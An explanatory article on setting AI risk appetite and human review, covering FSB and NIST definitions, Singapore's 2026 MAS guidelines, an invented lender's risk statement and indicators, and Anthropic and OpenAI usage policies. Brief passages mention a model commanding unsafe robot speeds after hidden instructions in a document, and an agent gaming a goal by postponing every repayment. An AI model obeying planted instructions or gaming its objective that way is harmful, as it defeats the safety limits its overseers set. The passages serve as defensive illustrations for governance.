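# AI risk appetite and human review of financial, health, legal and safety decisions

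## What risk appetite and human review mean

Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. An AI risk appetite is how much loss or harm from AI systems the organisation will accept, and for what purpose. The organisation sets this out in a risk appetite statement, which the board of directors or an equivalent body approves.

Human review is a common control in risk appetite statements. Many organisations and some laws require a person to examine an AI system's output about a loan, a medical treatment, a court filing or a possible weapon before that output takes effect. An organisation has no good basis for choosing which decisions to reserve for a person until it has decided which errors it can tolerate, and reserving a decision achieves little if the person does not really examine it.

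### Where the idea comes from

Financial supervisors have defined risk appetite most precisely. The Financial Stability Board (2013), which coordinates national financial authorities and international standard setters, raised its expectations, citing the weak risk management that the global financial crisis had exposed at many financial institutions. One of its groups had reported in October 2011 that few institutions had a risk appetite framework they could measure and act on.

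The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) defines risk appetite as the total level and types of risk that an institution is willing to take on, within its risk capacity, to carry out its strategy. Risk capacity is the most risk it could take on without breaching its capital requirements, overstretching its systems and expertise, or failing in its obligations to customers and others. For example, a bank able to survive a loss of £1 billion might choose to put only £300 million at risk.

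Senior executives develop the risk appetite statement with the directors, the directors approve it, and the executives turn it into limits for each line of business. The Financial Stability Board observed that directors who approve a statement tend to understand it better than directors who only receive or note it. It advised supervisors to look for evidence, for instance in board minutes, that the directors had not rubber-stamped management's proposal. Rubber-stamping, or approving something without examining it, is also the typical way that human review of AI fails.

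Outside finance, the usual reference is the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its *Risk management* (2022), also known as ISO 31073, covers general terms for the risks that organisations face. The definition of risk appetite usually credited to ISO is the "amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to pursue or retain". The *Risk Appetite Explained Guide* from Airmic, a British association of risk and insurance professionals, also uses this definition. Pursuing a risk means taking it on for some gain, and retaining it means living with it. The definition does not require a capital figure, so a school or a charity can use it as readily as a bank. However, it leaves out the upper limit set by risk capacity, which the organisation has to remember separately.

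### Appetite, tolerance, limit and indicator

Writers on risk disagree about the terms related to risk appetite. The Financial Stability Board noted that authors give "risk tolerance" slightly different meanings and, for simplicity, kept only appetite and limits. Airmic keeps all three terms. It defines a limit as the most risk of a particular kind that the organisation will take, and tolerances as thresholds for warning managers when exposure drifts too far from its target. TechTarget's *How to define cyber-risk appetite as a security leader* similarly defines tolerance as the boundaries of acceptable variation around a business objective.

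Suppose a retailer runs a chatbot that grants refunds. It handles 10,000 requests a month, averaging £30 each. The four terms apply as follows, using hypothetical figures.

| Term | Meaning | For the refund chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Risk appetite | The amount and type of risk the retailer is willing to take in pursuit of its aims | Small losses from mistaken refunds are acceptable in return for fast answers; leaving customers without money the retailer owes them is not |
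| Risk tolerance | The measurable deviation from the appetite that the retailer accepts for this activity | Up to 2 wrong decisions in 100 |
| Risk limit | A figure or rule which, when reached, forces an action | At 4 errors in 100 in a weekly sample, the chatbot stops granting refunds |
| Risk indicator | A regularly measured quantity that shows whether the retailer is within its tolerance | The share of errors among 400 decisions that staff re-examine each week |

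A measured weekly error rate of 3% is outside the tolerance, and someone should find out why. At 4%, the chatbot must stop, even if nobody has found the cause. The limit is higher than 3% so that chance variation rarely stops a chatbot that is within its tolerance. If the chatbot errs exactly 2% of the time, a sample of 400 will contain 8 errors on average, but by chance it will contain 12 or more (3%) in about one week in nine. A 3% limit would shut the chatbot down each time. The sample will contain 16 or more errors (4%) in fewer than one week in a hundred.

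The choice of indicator matters as much as the number set for it. At the tolerated rate, the chatbot makes 200 wrong decisions a month. If all were mistaken payments of average size, the retailer would lose £6,000, but if all were mistaken refusals, it would lose nothing directly and 200 customers would be out of pocket. An indicator that counted only the retailer's losses would therefore make the chatbot that refused most often look safest. The Financial Stability Board told institutions to consider their customers' interests when deciding how much risk to accept, and to add qualitative statements about risks that are hard to quantify, such as misconduct. The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP, 2025) recommends short qualitative statements of this sort, each tied to its own risk indicators.

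### What NIST leaves to the organisation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Its opening chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), defines risk tolerance as the readiness to bear risk in order to achieve one's objectives, a definition adapted from an older ISO vocabulary. This is closer to what the Financial Stability Board calls risk appetite than to a figure such as 2 errors in 100. NIST's cybersecurity work distinguishes appetite from tolerance, and *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both. When an AI policy uses the term "risk tolerance", it helps to check whether it means a general willingness to take risks or a number.

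NIST does not prescribe a level of risk tolerance. It says that acceptable risk depends heavily on context and use, and that organisations should first follow any existing rules from their law, sector or profession. Where no such guidelines exist, organisations "should define reasonable risk tolerance", and NIST leaves them to decide what is reasonable. If severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present, NIST says development and deployment should cease safely until the organisation can manage the risk. NIST also says that the organisation's governing authorities set the policies that direct risk tolerance, and that management then fits the technical work to those policies.

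So the framework helps an organisation manage risk against a tolerance it has already chosen, but gives much less help with choosing one. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where difficulties in specifying tolerances remain unresolved. One obstacle it names is establishing a human baseline. To judge an error rate of 2%, the retailer needs to know how often its own staff get refunds wrong, and few organisations have measured their staff as closely as their software. A baseline is much harder to establish for diagnosis than for refunds.

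As of August 2026, NIST was revising the framework. The White House had instructed NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The passage on risk tolerance mentions none of these topics.

An organisation also has to decide how strict to be with each use of AI. That depends on materiality, meaning how much the use could harm the organisation, its customers or others. AI Forum New Zealand's *Align with Organisational Risk Appetite* suggests that a simple guide may be enough for low-risk uses, while higher-risk systems may need clear thresholds and escalation (passing a case to someone with more authority or expertise).

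### Advising, deciding and acting

The harm a wrong output can do depends partly on what the system is allowed to do. A retailer's chatbot that handles refund requests might advise, decide or act. If it advises, it drafts a recommendation, and an employee grants or refuses the refund. If it decides, it settles the request itself, and the customer receives an answer that no employee has seen. If it acts, it also has access to the payment account, so it sends the money and may close the customer's account. Bad advice harms nobody until someone follows it. The retailer can sometimes withdraw a bad decision before any money moves, but after a bad action it has to recover the money or reverse the change, if it still can.

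Whether a chatbot advises or decides depends on the staff as well as the software. If employees accept every recommendation, the chatbot is in effect making the decisions, so the legal test in some places is whether a person's involvement was meaningful. Even when a chatbot only advises, its output may need checking. A draft NIST guide to using AI in cybersecurity assessments calls for qualified staff to review AI-generated content every time before an organisation uses it in a decision, according to *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* in the trade publication MeriTalk.

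### Before, during and after

A person can check an AI output before it takes effect (prior review), watch the system while it acts and stop it if necessary (live supervision), or check a decision after it takes effect, either as part of a sample or on appeal (later review).

Sources define the terms for human review differently, so the phrase "a human in the loop" in a policy does not by itself establish when a person reviews the system's output. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* defines "human-in-the-loop" as a person approving each decision before anyone acts on it, "human-on-the-loop" as real-time monitoring, and "human-in-command" as broader control over how people use and evaluate the system. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes human-in-the-loop as real-time feedback. Its example of human-in-command is a researcher who approves, modifies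 or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, which would be human-in-the-loop under the New Zealand definitions.

Of these controls, only prior review can stop a single bad decision before it reaches anyone. But at three minutes each, reviewing the retailer's 10,000 monthly requests would take 500 hours of work. Kandikatla and Radeljić point out that the delay can hinder a swift decision in a medical emergency. Prior review can also miss patterns. An employee who reads one request at a time may find each refusal defensible and never notice that the chatbot refuses customers who write in broken English twice as often as others. And prior review can catch errors only in the decisions that the rule sends to the reviewer. If the retailer requires approval only for refunds above £200, no one checks the refusals.

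Live supervision suits a system that makes many small decisions and occasionally goes badly wrong. If a chatbot starts issuing refunds at ten times the normal rate, a supervisor can halt it but cannot recover the money already sent. The supervisor will probably miss an isolated error among hundreds of ordinary conversations. Some systems reduce the supervisor's workload by flagging difficult cases. Kandikatla and Radeljić give the example of software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and passes the ones it cannot handle to a person. However, the software will not flag a case that it misreads without detecting the error. Failures of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, may also unfold faster than people can respond. Participants at a NIST workshop on AI incidents gave this warning, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response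 Road Map*.

Later review comes too late to prevent the error in the case under review, but it lets the organisation correct the error, compensate the customer and prevent similar errors. A large enough sample can also reveal patterns that an employee reading single cases would miss. The value of later review depends on whether the harm is reversible. A three-week delay does little harm to a customer waiting for a refund but may seriously harm a patient waiting for treatment. Sampling and appeals also find different errors. Customers appeal against refusals but seldom against refunds they should not have received, so a retailer that relied on appeals alone would never learn how much it was overpaying.

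### What makes a review count

A reviewer needs information, time, competence and the authority to change the outcome. AI Forum New Zealand similarly lists knowledge, authority and support, and asks for oversight that is "active and empowered, not symbolic".

For the refund chatbot, information means the order record and the customer's own messages. A reviewer who sees only the chatbot's summary can check little beyond whether the summary is consistent with itself. If the retailer gives all 10,000 requests to one employee who works 150 hours a month, the time available for each request is 54 seconds. Competence means knowing the refund policy, the relevant consumer law and how this chatbot tends to fail. Authority, for Kandikatla and Radeljić, implies the independence to question and challenge AI outputs rather than defer to them. Even small obstacles can weaken that authority. For example,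 an employee who needs a manager's signature to overrule the chatbot, but not to agree with it, will mostly agree.

If any of the four is missing, the review becomes rubber-stamping, however conscientious the reviewer. Even all four may not be enough, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote Ben Green's (2022) argument that people cannot perform the oversight that policies require, and that such policies lend legitimacy to faulty government algorithms. Green would make institutions, not individual overseers, the central safeguard. Kandikatla and Radeljić also report a concern that a person assigned to oversee an opaque system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when the system fails.

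### A vague sentence and a usable one

A retailer might write a common kind of risk appetite statement, such as "We have a low appetite for AI risk in customer service." A usable version might be, "We accept up to 2 wrong decisions in 100 from the refund chatbot so that most customers get an answer within a minute. A trained member of the support team decides every refusal and every refund above £200. The chatbot stops granting refunds if the error rate in a weekly sample reaches 4 in 100."

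No result could breach the vague version, so a support manager who sees 3 errors in 100 cannot tell whether that is a problem, and an engineer cannot tell whether to build a check at £200 or at £2,000. With the usable version, both can tell, and the directors can see what they are getting in exchange for the errors. It also requires a person to review every refusal, which a rule about large refunds alone would not.

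Vague statements have a place. Airmic lists "We have a low appetite for risk" among its examples of qualitative statements, alongside measurable ones such as keeping customer satisfaction at 95% or above, but adds that organisations should break high-level statements down into specific tolerances and limits. A measurable limit, however, covers only what it counts. Mistaken refunds of £5 and £190 each count as one error, so the retailer would want a second indicator, the total paid out each day, to catch a fault that sends £190 to everyone who asks.

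## How a bank sets its AI risk appetite: Singapore's 2026 guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution in Singapore and to all forms of AI, including AI agents. Under the guidelines, a bank's directors and senior managers set its appetite for AI risk, the bank lists and rates its uses of AI, and the rating determines how strict the controls are.

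MAS issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. In 2024 it reviewed how key banks were using AI, and in November 2025 it published a draft of the guidelines. The guidelines set out MAS's supervisory expectations and are not a statute. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *From Principles To Practice* (2026) groups Singapore with the UK and Australia, which rely mainly on existing obligations and supervisory expectations. In the European Union, by contrast, binding duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that assess a person's creditworthiness.

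### What the board decides

MAS expects the board and senior management to set a clear risk appetite and the frameworks, policies and procedures for managing AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. They must also review those policies regularly and establish how staff report AI incidents internally, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. The guidelines are principles-based, so each institution has to choose its own figures.

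A bank that starts using AI before it has made these choices may find it hard to add governance later. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found firms that had done this, according to The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. When risks emerged, these firms had no clear way to escalate issues or challenge decisions, and the governance they added afterwards left gaps in accountability. The authority's examples of good practice, published on 19 October 2026, include a clear risk appetite that guides where and how a firm deploys AI.

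The board also has to consider what it would lose by refusing to use AI. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board tells institutions to recognise the risk of not using AI, including a weaker ability to detect and manage cyber threats. If directors look only at the losses AI might cause, zero appetite will always seem safest, even for a fraud detector that stops more theft than its mistakes cost.

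### Listing the uses and rating them

MAS expects a bank to keep an inventory of its AI, because a bank that does not know where it uses AI cannot tell whether it is within its risk appetite. According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*, each entry under the 2025 draft would record the system's purpose, scope, model type, data, dependencies, stage of use, materiality rating, validation status and responsible staff, with links to its documentation. The Straits Times mentions approved modes of use, training data and accountable people among the details in the final version.

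If a supplier discovers a fault in a language model, a bank that has recorded dependencies can find every service that uses the model. Without that record, the bank might switch off its customer chatbot but overlook that the same model also summarises loan applications. Recording the approved mode of use can reveal, for example, that an advisory system has in effect begun to make the decisions.

The bank then rates the materiality of each use. MAS's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) sets out the draft's three dimensions: impact (the harm a failure could cause), complexity (how hard the system is to understand and control) and reliance (how much the bank depends on it). According to The Straits Times, the factors in the final guidelines include the potential consequences of poor performance and the extent of the system's autonomy.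 The first is close to impact, and the second relates to reliance. A bank that built its ratings on the draft should still check them against the final wording.

According to Mondaq, the draft called for banks to rate both the inherent risk, before any controls, and the residual risk that remains after them. Suppose a bank rates a credit model's inherent risk as high but its residual risk as medium because an officer reviews every refusal. If the officers start confirming refusals without checking them, the residual risk returns to high even though the model and the policy haven't changed.

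### Credit, insurance and emails

MAS wants stricter scrutiny and stronger controls for AI that makes credit decisions, underwrites insurance or otherwise has a high impact on customers. In credit and insurance, it is particularly concerned about unfair access to or denial of financial products, according to The Straits Times. If a lender refuses a good borrower, it loses some interest, but the borrower may be unable to replace a broken-down van and keep working.

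Basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential or client information, are enough where poor AI performance is unlikely to have a material adverse impact on the institution, its customers or other stakeholders. The guidelines' examples are drafting and proofreading emails, summarising notes of internal meetings and designing marketing materials.

Whether this lighter rule applies depends on how the AI is used, so it can cover one use of a language model and not another. An employee might use the model to shorten an internal email, which is harmless even if the result is clumsy. If the employee then asks it to explain to an applicant why the bank refused a loan, an invented reason could mislead the applicant about whether to appeal. A bank that approves "email drafting" in general has not decided which of these uses it allows. In marketing, a poor choice of colours for a leaflet matters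 little, but a wrong interest rate may be serious.

### When a supplier's AI exceeds the appetite

Many institutions buy their AI or use it inside other software. Under the guidelines, they remain accountable for it even if a third party developed or operates it. Before using a supplier's tool, an institution should consider how transparent and explainable the tool is and what would happen if it behaved unexpectedly.

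The institution should also obtain enough assurance from the supplier that the tool suits its intended use. If there are practical limits or gaps in that assurance, the institution should add compensating controls, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*. For instance, if a supplier will not disclose how it trained a model, a bank could test the model on the bank's own past applications and have staff check a larger sample of the model's decisions.

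If the bank still cannot bring the risk within its appetite, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. "Should consider" is weaker than an automatic duty to stop, but the bank needs a measurable appetite to tell when a supplier has exceeded it. Replacement may be a poor option if the bank has no second supplier or its staff can no longer do the work themselves, so the bank needs to consider both possibilities before it signs the contract.

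### What the industry objected to, and when the rules apply

The consultation on the draft closed on 31 January 2026. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asian securities and financial markets firms, warned of unnecessary burdens and obstacles to innovation. It asked MAS to base oversight on the context, use and impact of AI, and to rely on existing frameworks, such as its Technology Risk Management Guidelines, so that firms would not have to run parallel processes. This duplication especially concerned ASIFMA where AI tools are embedded in services that are not specifically about AI.

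The objection has some force. A bank may already assess a piece of software for cybersecurity, outsourcing and data protection. If the supplier adds a button that summarises documents, a fourth full assessment might delay a useful feature without finding anything new. But the existing assessments may not test whether the summaries are accurate. A sensible compromise is to add that test to one of them.

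MAS moved partly in that direction. According to Mondaq, the draft called for dedicated cross-functional oversight at institutions with material exposure to AI risk. In the final version, institutions may meet this expectation through existing governance structures that provide adequate oversight and coordination, without creating an AI committee just for this purpose. Respondents had also asked whether basic policies could ever suffice, and MAS addressed this with the lighter rule for low-impact uses. It did not relax accountability for suppliers' AI in the same way.

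It also gave institutions more time than the 12 months the draft proposed. They have until 7 October 2027 to meet Sections 3 and 4, which cover oversight by the board and senior management and the systems for identifying, listing and rating AI, and until 7 October 2028 to meet Sections 5 and 6, which cover controls over the life of a system, suppliers' AI, staff skills and technology. Human oversight falls under the later deadline. A bank could therefore identify a credit model as high risk in 2027 and have another year before MAS expects it to meet the guidelines on human oversight of that model, though a bank with a sensible risk appetite would not wait that long.

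Project MindForge, a partnership between MAS and the industry, offers institutions help with implementation. In March 2026, a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners completed a toolkit covering traditional, generative and agentic AI, according to MAS's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) describes the toolkit's operationalisation handbook as detailed guidance on putting a risk framework into practice. Case studies supplement the handbook, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Since the handbook came out more than six months before the final guidelines, a bank that follows it should check for differences.

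### The Financial Stability Board's practices and AI agents

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), whose 2013 principles shaped how banks define risk appetite, published its own guidance on AI eight days after MAS. It had consulted on a draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in June. Both versions contain 12 practices. Four cover governance across the organisation, including aligning AI with the institution's risk appetite, and the other eight cover individual systems from selection to retirement.

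The FSB and MAS agree on much of the procedure. Both begin with the board, assess the materiality of each use and apply stronger controls to riskier uses. But the FSB's practices are not binding. Its draft calls them a "menu" and disclaims any intention to set an international standard. A bank could use them to improve its policy without having to meet a deadline, whereas MAS has set deadlines and supervises the institutions that have to meet them.

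The FSB is more specific about AI agents, however. In its final guidance, it tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and calls for more intensive oversight in higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) explains that how much oversight a use needs depends on its materiality and risk, and on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability. MAS's guidelines also cover agents, but MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful.

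The FSB's final version also drops its earlier advice to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees" and warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. A bank might let a junior employee postpone loan repayments and trust that person to understand the purpose. An agent with the same authority and an instruction to reduce late payments could postpone every repayment, leaving the bank with no late payments but no income from the loans. The bank therefore needs to set explicit limits for the agent on matters that it might leave to an employee's common sense.

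Those limits can also become out of date. An agent's abilities may change when it gets new tools or prompts, as the FSB notes in a passage quoted by PYMNTS. A bank that rated an agent when it could only read account records should rate it again before allowing it to change them. Two days after the guidelines came out, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said that institutions must be able to ensure that agents act within users' instructions, institutional policies and risk limits (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*).

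### Drafting a statement: an invented lender

The small lender in this example is invented, as are all its figures. It makes personal loans of up to S$10,000 in Singapore, receives 5,000 applications a month and buys its credit model from a supplier. The model approves 3,000 applications by itself and sends the other 2,000 to lending officers with a recommendation to refuse. An AI agent also changes repayment dates for existing borrowers, and employees use a language model to draft emails.

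The lender begins by rating these uses, borrowing the three dimensions from MAS's draft.

| Use | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | Materiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model | High: affects who gets a loan | Medium: the supplier can explain each score | High: approves loans alone | High |
| Repayment agent | Medium: changes when borrowers pay | High: plans its own steps | High: changes accounts directly | High |
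| Email drafting | Low: an employee checks and sends each email | High: uses a large language model | Low: employees can write emails themselves | Low |

The lender rates email drafting as low risk even though the technology is complex, because an employee can easily correct a bad draft and nobody depends on the tool. It considers impact first because adding up points for each dimension might give a harmless use of a complex model the same rating as a dangerous use of a simple one.

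Next, the directors decide how much they are willing to lose in return for the benefits of automatic approval. It saves officers 12 minutes an application, or 600 hours a month, and gives most applicants an answer within minutes. The lender could lose S$10 million in a year without breaching its capital requirements, but the directors are willing to lose only S$1.5 million a year on loans that the lending policy should have ruled out.

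The lender can turn that sum into a tolerance for wrong approvals. Each one loses the lender S$2,000 on average, so S$1.5 million covers the losses on 750, or about 2.1% of the 36,000 loans the model approves each year. The lender rounds this down to 2%, or 60 wrong approvals a month. The calculation leaves out the harm to borrowers who take on debts they cannot afford, so the directors should also ask whether they could defend 60 such loans a month to the people who received them.

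The same method would give a poor answer for refusals, because the lender loses little when it turns away a good borrower. The directors instead start from the harm to the applicant and require an officer to examine every application before the lender refuses it. They set a tolerance of 2 wrong refusals for every 100 applications that the model sends to the officers, which still allows 40 people a month to be refused a loan they qualified for. If the directors find that unacceptable, they need to pay for better reviews or a better model, because setting the tolerance at zero would not remove the errors.

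After these decisions, the statement might read:

> We use AI to give most loan applicants an answer within minutes. In return, we accept losses of up to S$1.5 million a year on loans that our policy should have ruled out. We accept up to 2 wrong approvals in 100, and up to 2 wrong refusals in every 100 applications sent to our officers. A lending officer examines every application before we refuse it. Our AI agent may postpone a repayment once, by up to 14 days; an employee must approve any other change to a loan. Employees may use AI to draft emails, but may not enter customers' details or ask it to explain a refusal. We will limit, suspend or replace any supplier's AI that we cannot keep within these bounds.

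### Indicators that lead to action

Employees can learn from the statement what the lender wants, but they also need to know how to measure it and when to act. Each month, officers reassess 400 approved applications and 400 of those sent for review, without seeing the model's recommendation or the original decision. These samples can only detect departures from the lending policy, so the lender also tracks missed first payments. If the policy is too generous, every approval may look correct until borrowers fail to pay.

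| Indicator | Tolerance | Limit | Action at the limit | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals in a monthly sample of 400 | 8 | 16, or at least 12 in two consecutive months | The model stops approving loans | Head of lending |
| Wrong refusals in a monthly sample of 400 applications sent for review | 8 | 16, or at least 12 in two consecutive months | Officers decide without seeing the model's recommendation | Head of lending |
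| Borrowers who miss their first payment | 3% | 5% | The model stops approving loans | Head of credit risk |
| Repayments postponed by the agent in a day | 60 | 120 | The agent loses access to accounts | Head of customer accounts |

The rule about two consecutive months exists because a single sample can easily miss a problem. If the model's true rate of wrong approvals rises to 4%, a sample of 400 will contain 16 errors on average and will reach the limit only slightly more than half the time. With that limit alone, the lender would have about a 22% chance of missing the problem two months in a row. The two-month rule reduces that chance to about 10%. It will also cause a few false alarms, because a model that errs exactly 2% of the time will produce at least 12 errors in both samples in about 1 in 80 pairs of consecutive months.

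Suppose the lender finds 13 wrong approvals in its March sample and 14 in its April sample. Neither count reaches 16, but together they trigger the limit. The head of lending must turn off automatic approval that day, even if the supplier believes the results are bad luck.

Turning off the model would end automatic approval, leaving the lender's officers to review all 5,000 applications. The lender employs four officers for 150 hours a month each, which is enough for the 2,000 usual reviews and the samples. Even if they stopped sampling, they could decide only 3,000 applications, and the other 2,000 applicants would have to wait or go elsewhere. Unless the directors have planned for this, perhaps by training reserve officers, the lender will be under strong pressure to ignore the limit and keep the model on.

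The lender also needs to know whether the officers are reviewing applications properly. Suppose 5% of the model's recommended refusals are wrong, or 100 a month. To stay within the tolerance of 40, the officers must catch at least 60. If they overturn only 20 recommendations, at least 80 wrong refusals remain, and the officers are probably rubber-stamping the model's recommendations. A low rate of overturned recommendations could also mean that the model is good, so the lender has to compare the rate with the errors in the sample.

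### Who may grant an exception

The head of lending may ask for an exception but may not grant one, because their bonus depends on how many loans the lender makes. The chief risk officer may approve minor exceptions, such as postponing a monthly sample by two weeks. Only the directors' risk committee may let the model resume automatic approval before the lender has found and fixed the cause of the errors, and only for 30 days. Only the full board could let the lender refuse an applicant without an officer examining the application, and it would have to change the statement to do so.

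A request for an exception should include the expected loss. If the model keeps approving 3,000 loans a month with a 4% error rate, the lender can expect 120 wrong approvals and a loss of S$240,000 a month, twice what it tolerates. The committee might still agree if the officers have a serious backlog, but it could cap automatic approvals at S$3,000 a loan and double the sample. The lender records the reason, the conditions and the end date in its inventory. After 30 days, automatic approval stops again unless the committee has made a new decision.

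## Which decisions must wait for a person: the rules of Anthropic and OpenAI

A company that builds on another company's AI model has to follow its supplier's rules on human review as well as its own. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, both publish usage policies, and customers who break them can lose access. Each policy in effect limits the risk customers may take by identifying decisions they may not leave to AI alone. Neither policy sets an error rate below which customers may drop human review, so the requirement applies however accurate the model is.

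### Anthropic's eleven areas

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to Claude, including businesses that use it through a cloud provider or reseller. Anthropic announced the current version on 8 October 2026, to take effect on 12 November, according to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), by the law firm Marks & Clerk. This version of the policy requires human review of "high-risk AI recommendations" in eleven areas.

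| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advising someone on a specific legal matter; preparing documents for them to file |
| Medical | Diagnosing a condition; changing a dose |
| Finance | Recommending a particular investment to someone; preparing their tax return |
| Credit | Approving or refusing a loan; setting its rate |
| Insurance | Pricing a policy; deciding a claim |
| Housing | Ranking rental applications; starting an eviction |
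| Employment | Rejecting a candidate; changing a worker's shifts |
| Education and credentials | Admitting a student; revoking a professional licence |
| Healthcare access | Setting priority on a waiting list; ending a treatment |
| Public benefits and services | Deciding who is eligible for a benefit, or how much they get |
| Legal status and adjudication | Recommending the outcome of a civil case; determining asylum status |

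Anthropic requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" the recommendation before it reaches an individual who might rely on it, or before anyone uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one. The reviewer must also have the authority to change the recommendation, and remains responsible for its accuracy. Anthropic sets no minimum review time and does not list the information the reviewer must see. An insurer that gave a doctor ten seconds per case would have to argue that ten seconds is enough for a meaningful review.

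The customer must also tell the affected person that AI helped produce the advice or decision, though it need not name Claude.

The rule has several exclusions. Without a reviewer, Claude may explain how a blood pressure drug works, but it may not tell a particular patient to halve the dose. It may also help someone understand a decision they have already received from a qualified person. The invented lender's statement is stricter, since it bars employees from asking AI to explain a refusal. Internal research and summaries are exempt unless they are themselves the recommendation.

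Anthropic also exempts cases where the model applies a fixed rule or formula without judging the individual. If a lender tells Claude to refuse everyone who earns less than S$20,000 a year, no one has to review each refusal. Somebody chose that rule and can answer for it, but a bad rule could still harm thousands of applicants.

Even with human review, Anthropic prohibits customers from using Claude to make or suggest decisions in law enforcement or criminal justice, such as whom to arrest. But it may agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

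### When the AI controls equipment

A person cannot approve every movement of a robot arm, so Anthropic requires live supervision of dangerous equipment that acts on Claude's outputs without human approval. The rule covers equipment that can:

- move through spaces where people may be present
- apply force that could injure someone
- control hazardous energy or materials
- act on the human body, for example by giving a drug
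- control safety systems such as alarms and emergency shutoffs
- run industrial processes where a fault could injure people.

A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop, or hold a safe state, if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. In an experiment that Anthropic describes, a robot following its instructions sped towards a team of programmers, and the organiser had to grab it and switch it off. This worked because the robot was within reach and safe to grab, but neither would be true of a factory press.

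Limits on speed, force, dose and the like must not depend on the model. Suppose a warehouse tells Claude never to move a robot arm faster than half a metre a second. Claude might command a higher speed by mistake, or because someone hid instructions in a document it reads. The arm will still stay within the limit if its own controller enforces it.

These requirements do not apply when a qualified person reviews the commands before the equipment runs them, or when the equipment is a household device that can cause at most discomfort or inconvenience. Marks & Clerk also says that users must comply with Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, a specification for AI agents that operate physical devices, but that standard does not appear in the policy's requirements.

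### How Anthropic's rule changed

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, effective 6 June 2024, introduced the high-risk requirements. It listed seven areas, including the automatic generation of journalism for publication. A "qualified professional in that field" had to review advice to consumers or the public, and decisions about individuals, before the business released or finalised them.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), published in August, stated that the requirements applied only when outputs were consumer-facing, not to business-to-business interactions. This left some doubt about software that helps one business make decisions about people. For example, a recruitment firm whose software used Claude to rank candidates for an employer could have argued that this was business to business, because the ranking was shown to the employer and not to the candidates. But the policy also covered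 decision-making "directly affecting individuals or consumers", in the wording preserved in *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents.

The November 2026 version removes most of that doubt by listing the screening and ranking of candidates as high-risk. Businesses already had to disclose their use of AI if they presented the model's outputs directly to people. They must now also tell the person a decision is about, so a rejected candidate should learn that AI was involved even if they never see the ranking.

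Journalism is no longer on the list, and healthcare access, public benefits and legal status are each listed as separate areas. Anthropic has also replaced "qualified professional" with "qualified person", so an experienced lending officer without a professional title can review loans if the law doesn't require a licence.

### OpenAI's change from decisions to actions

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), published on 21 October and effective from 20 November, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The previous version, from October 2025, referred to high-stakes "decisions" instead of "actions".

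OpenAI now specifies that the rule also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that have a material effect on someone's rights, safety, use of essential services or similarly important interests. The change matters most for AI agents. For example, submitting a visa application with the wrong date of birth can be a high-stakes action under the new wording, even though the agent's developer might say that it only filled in a form and decided nothing.

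OpenAI's policy lists twelve sensitive areas: employment; housing; education; credit and other financial activities; insurance; medicine; law; migration; essential government services; critical infrastructure; the safety components of products; and national security, intelligence and law enforcement. The earlier list, which Practice Source reproduces, was almost the same, but it had separate entries for national security and law enforcement and omitted intelligence. OpenAI introduces the current list with "such as", so other areas can count too.

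A separate rule bars customers from offering AI tools that give people tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Customers also may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials.

### Where the two policies differ

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Recommendations about individuals in eleven defined areas, and six kinds of physical action | Steps that materially affect a person's interests, in twelve listed areas and others like them |
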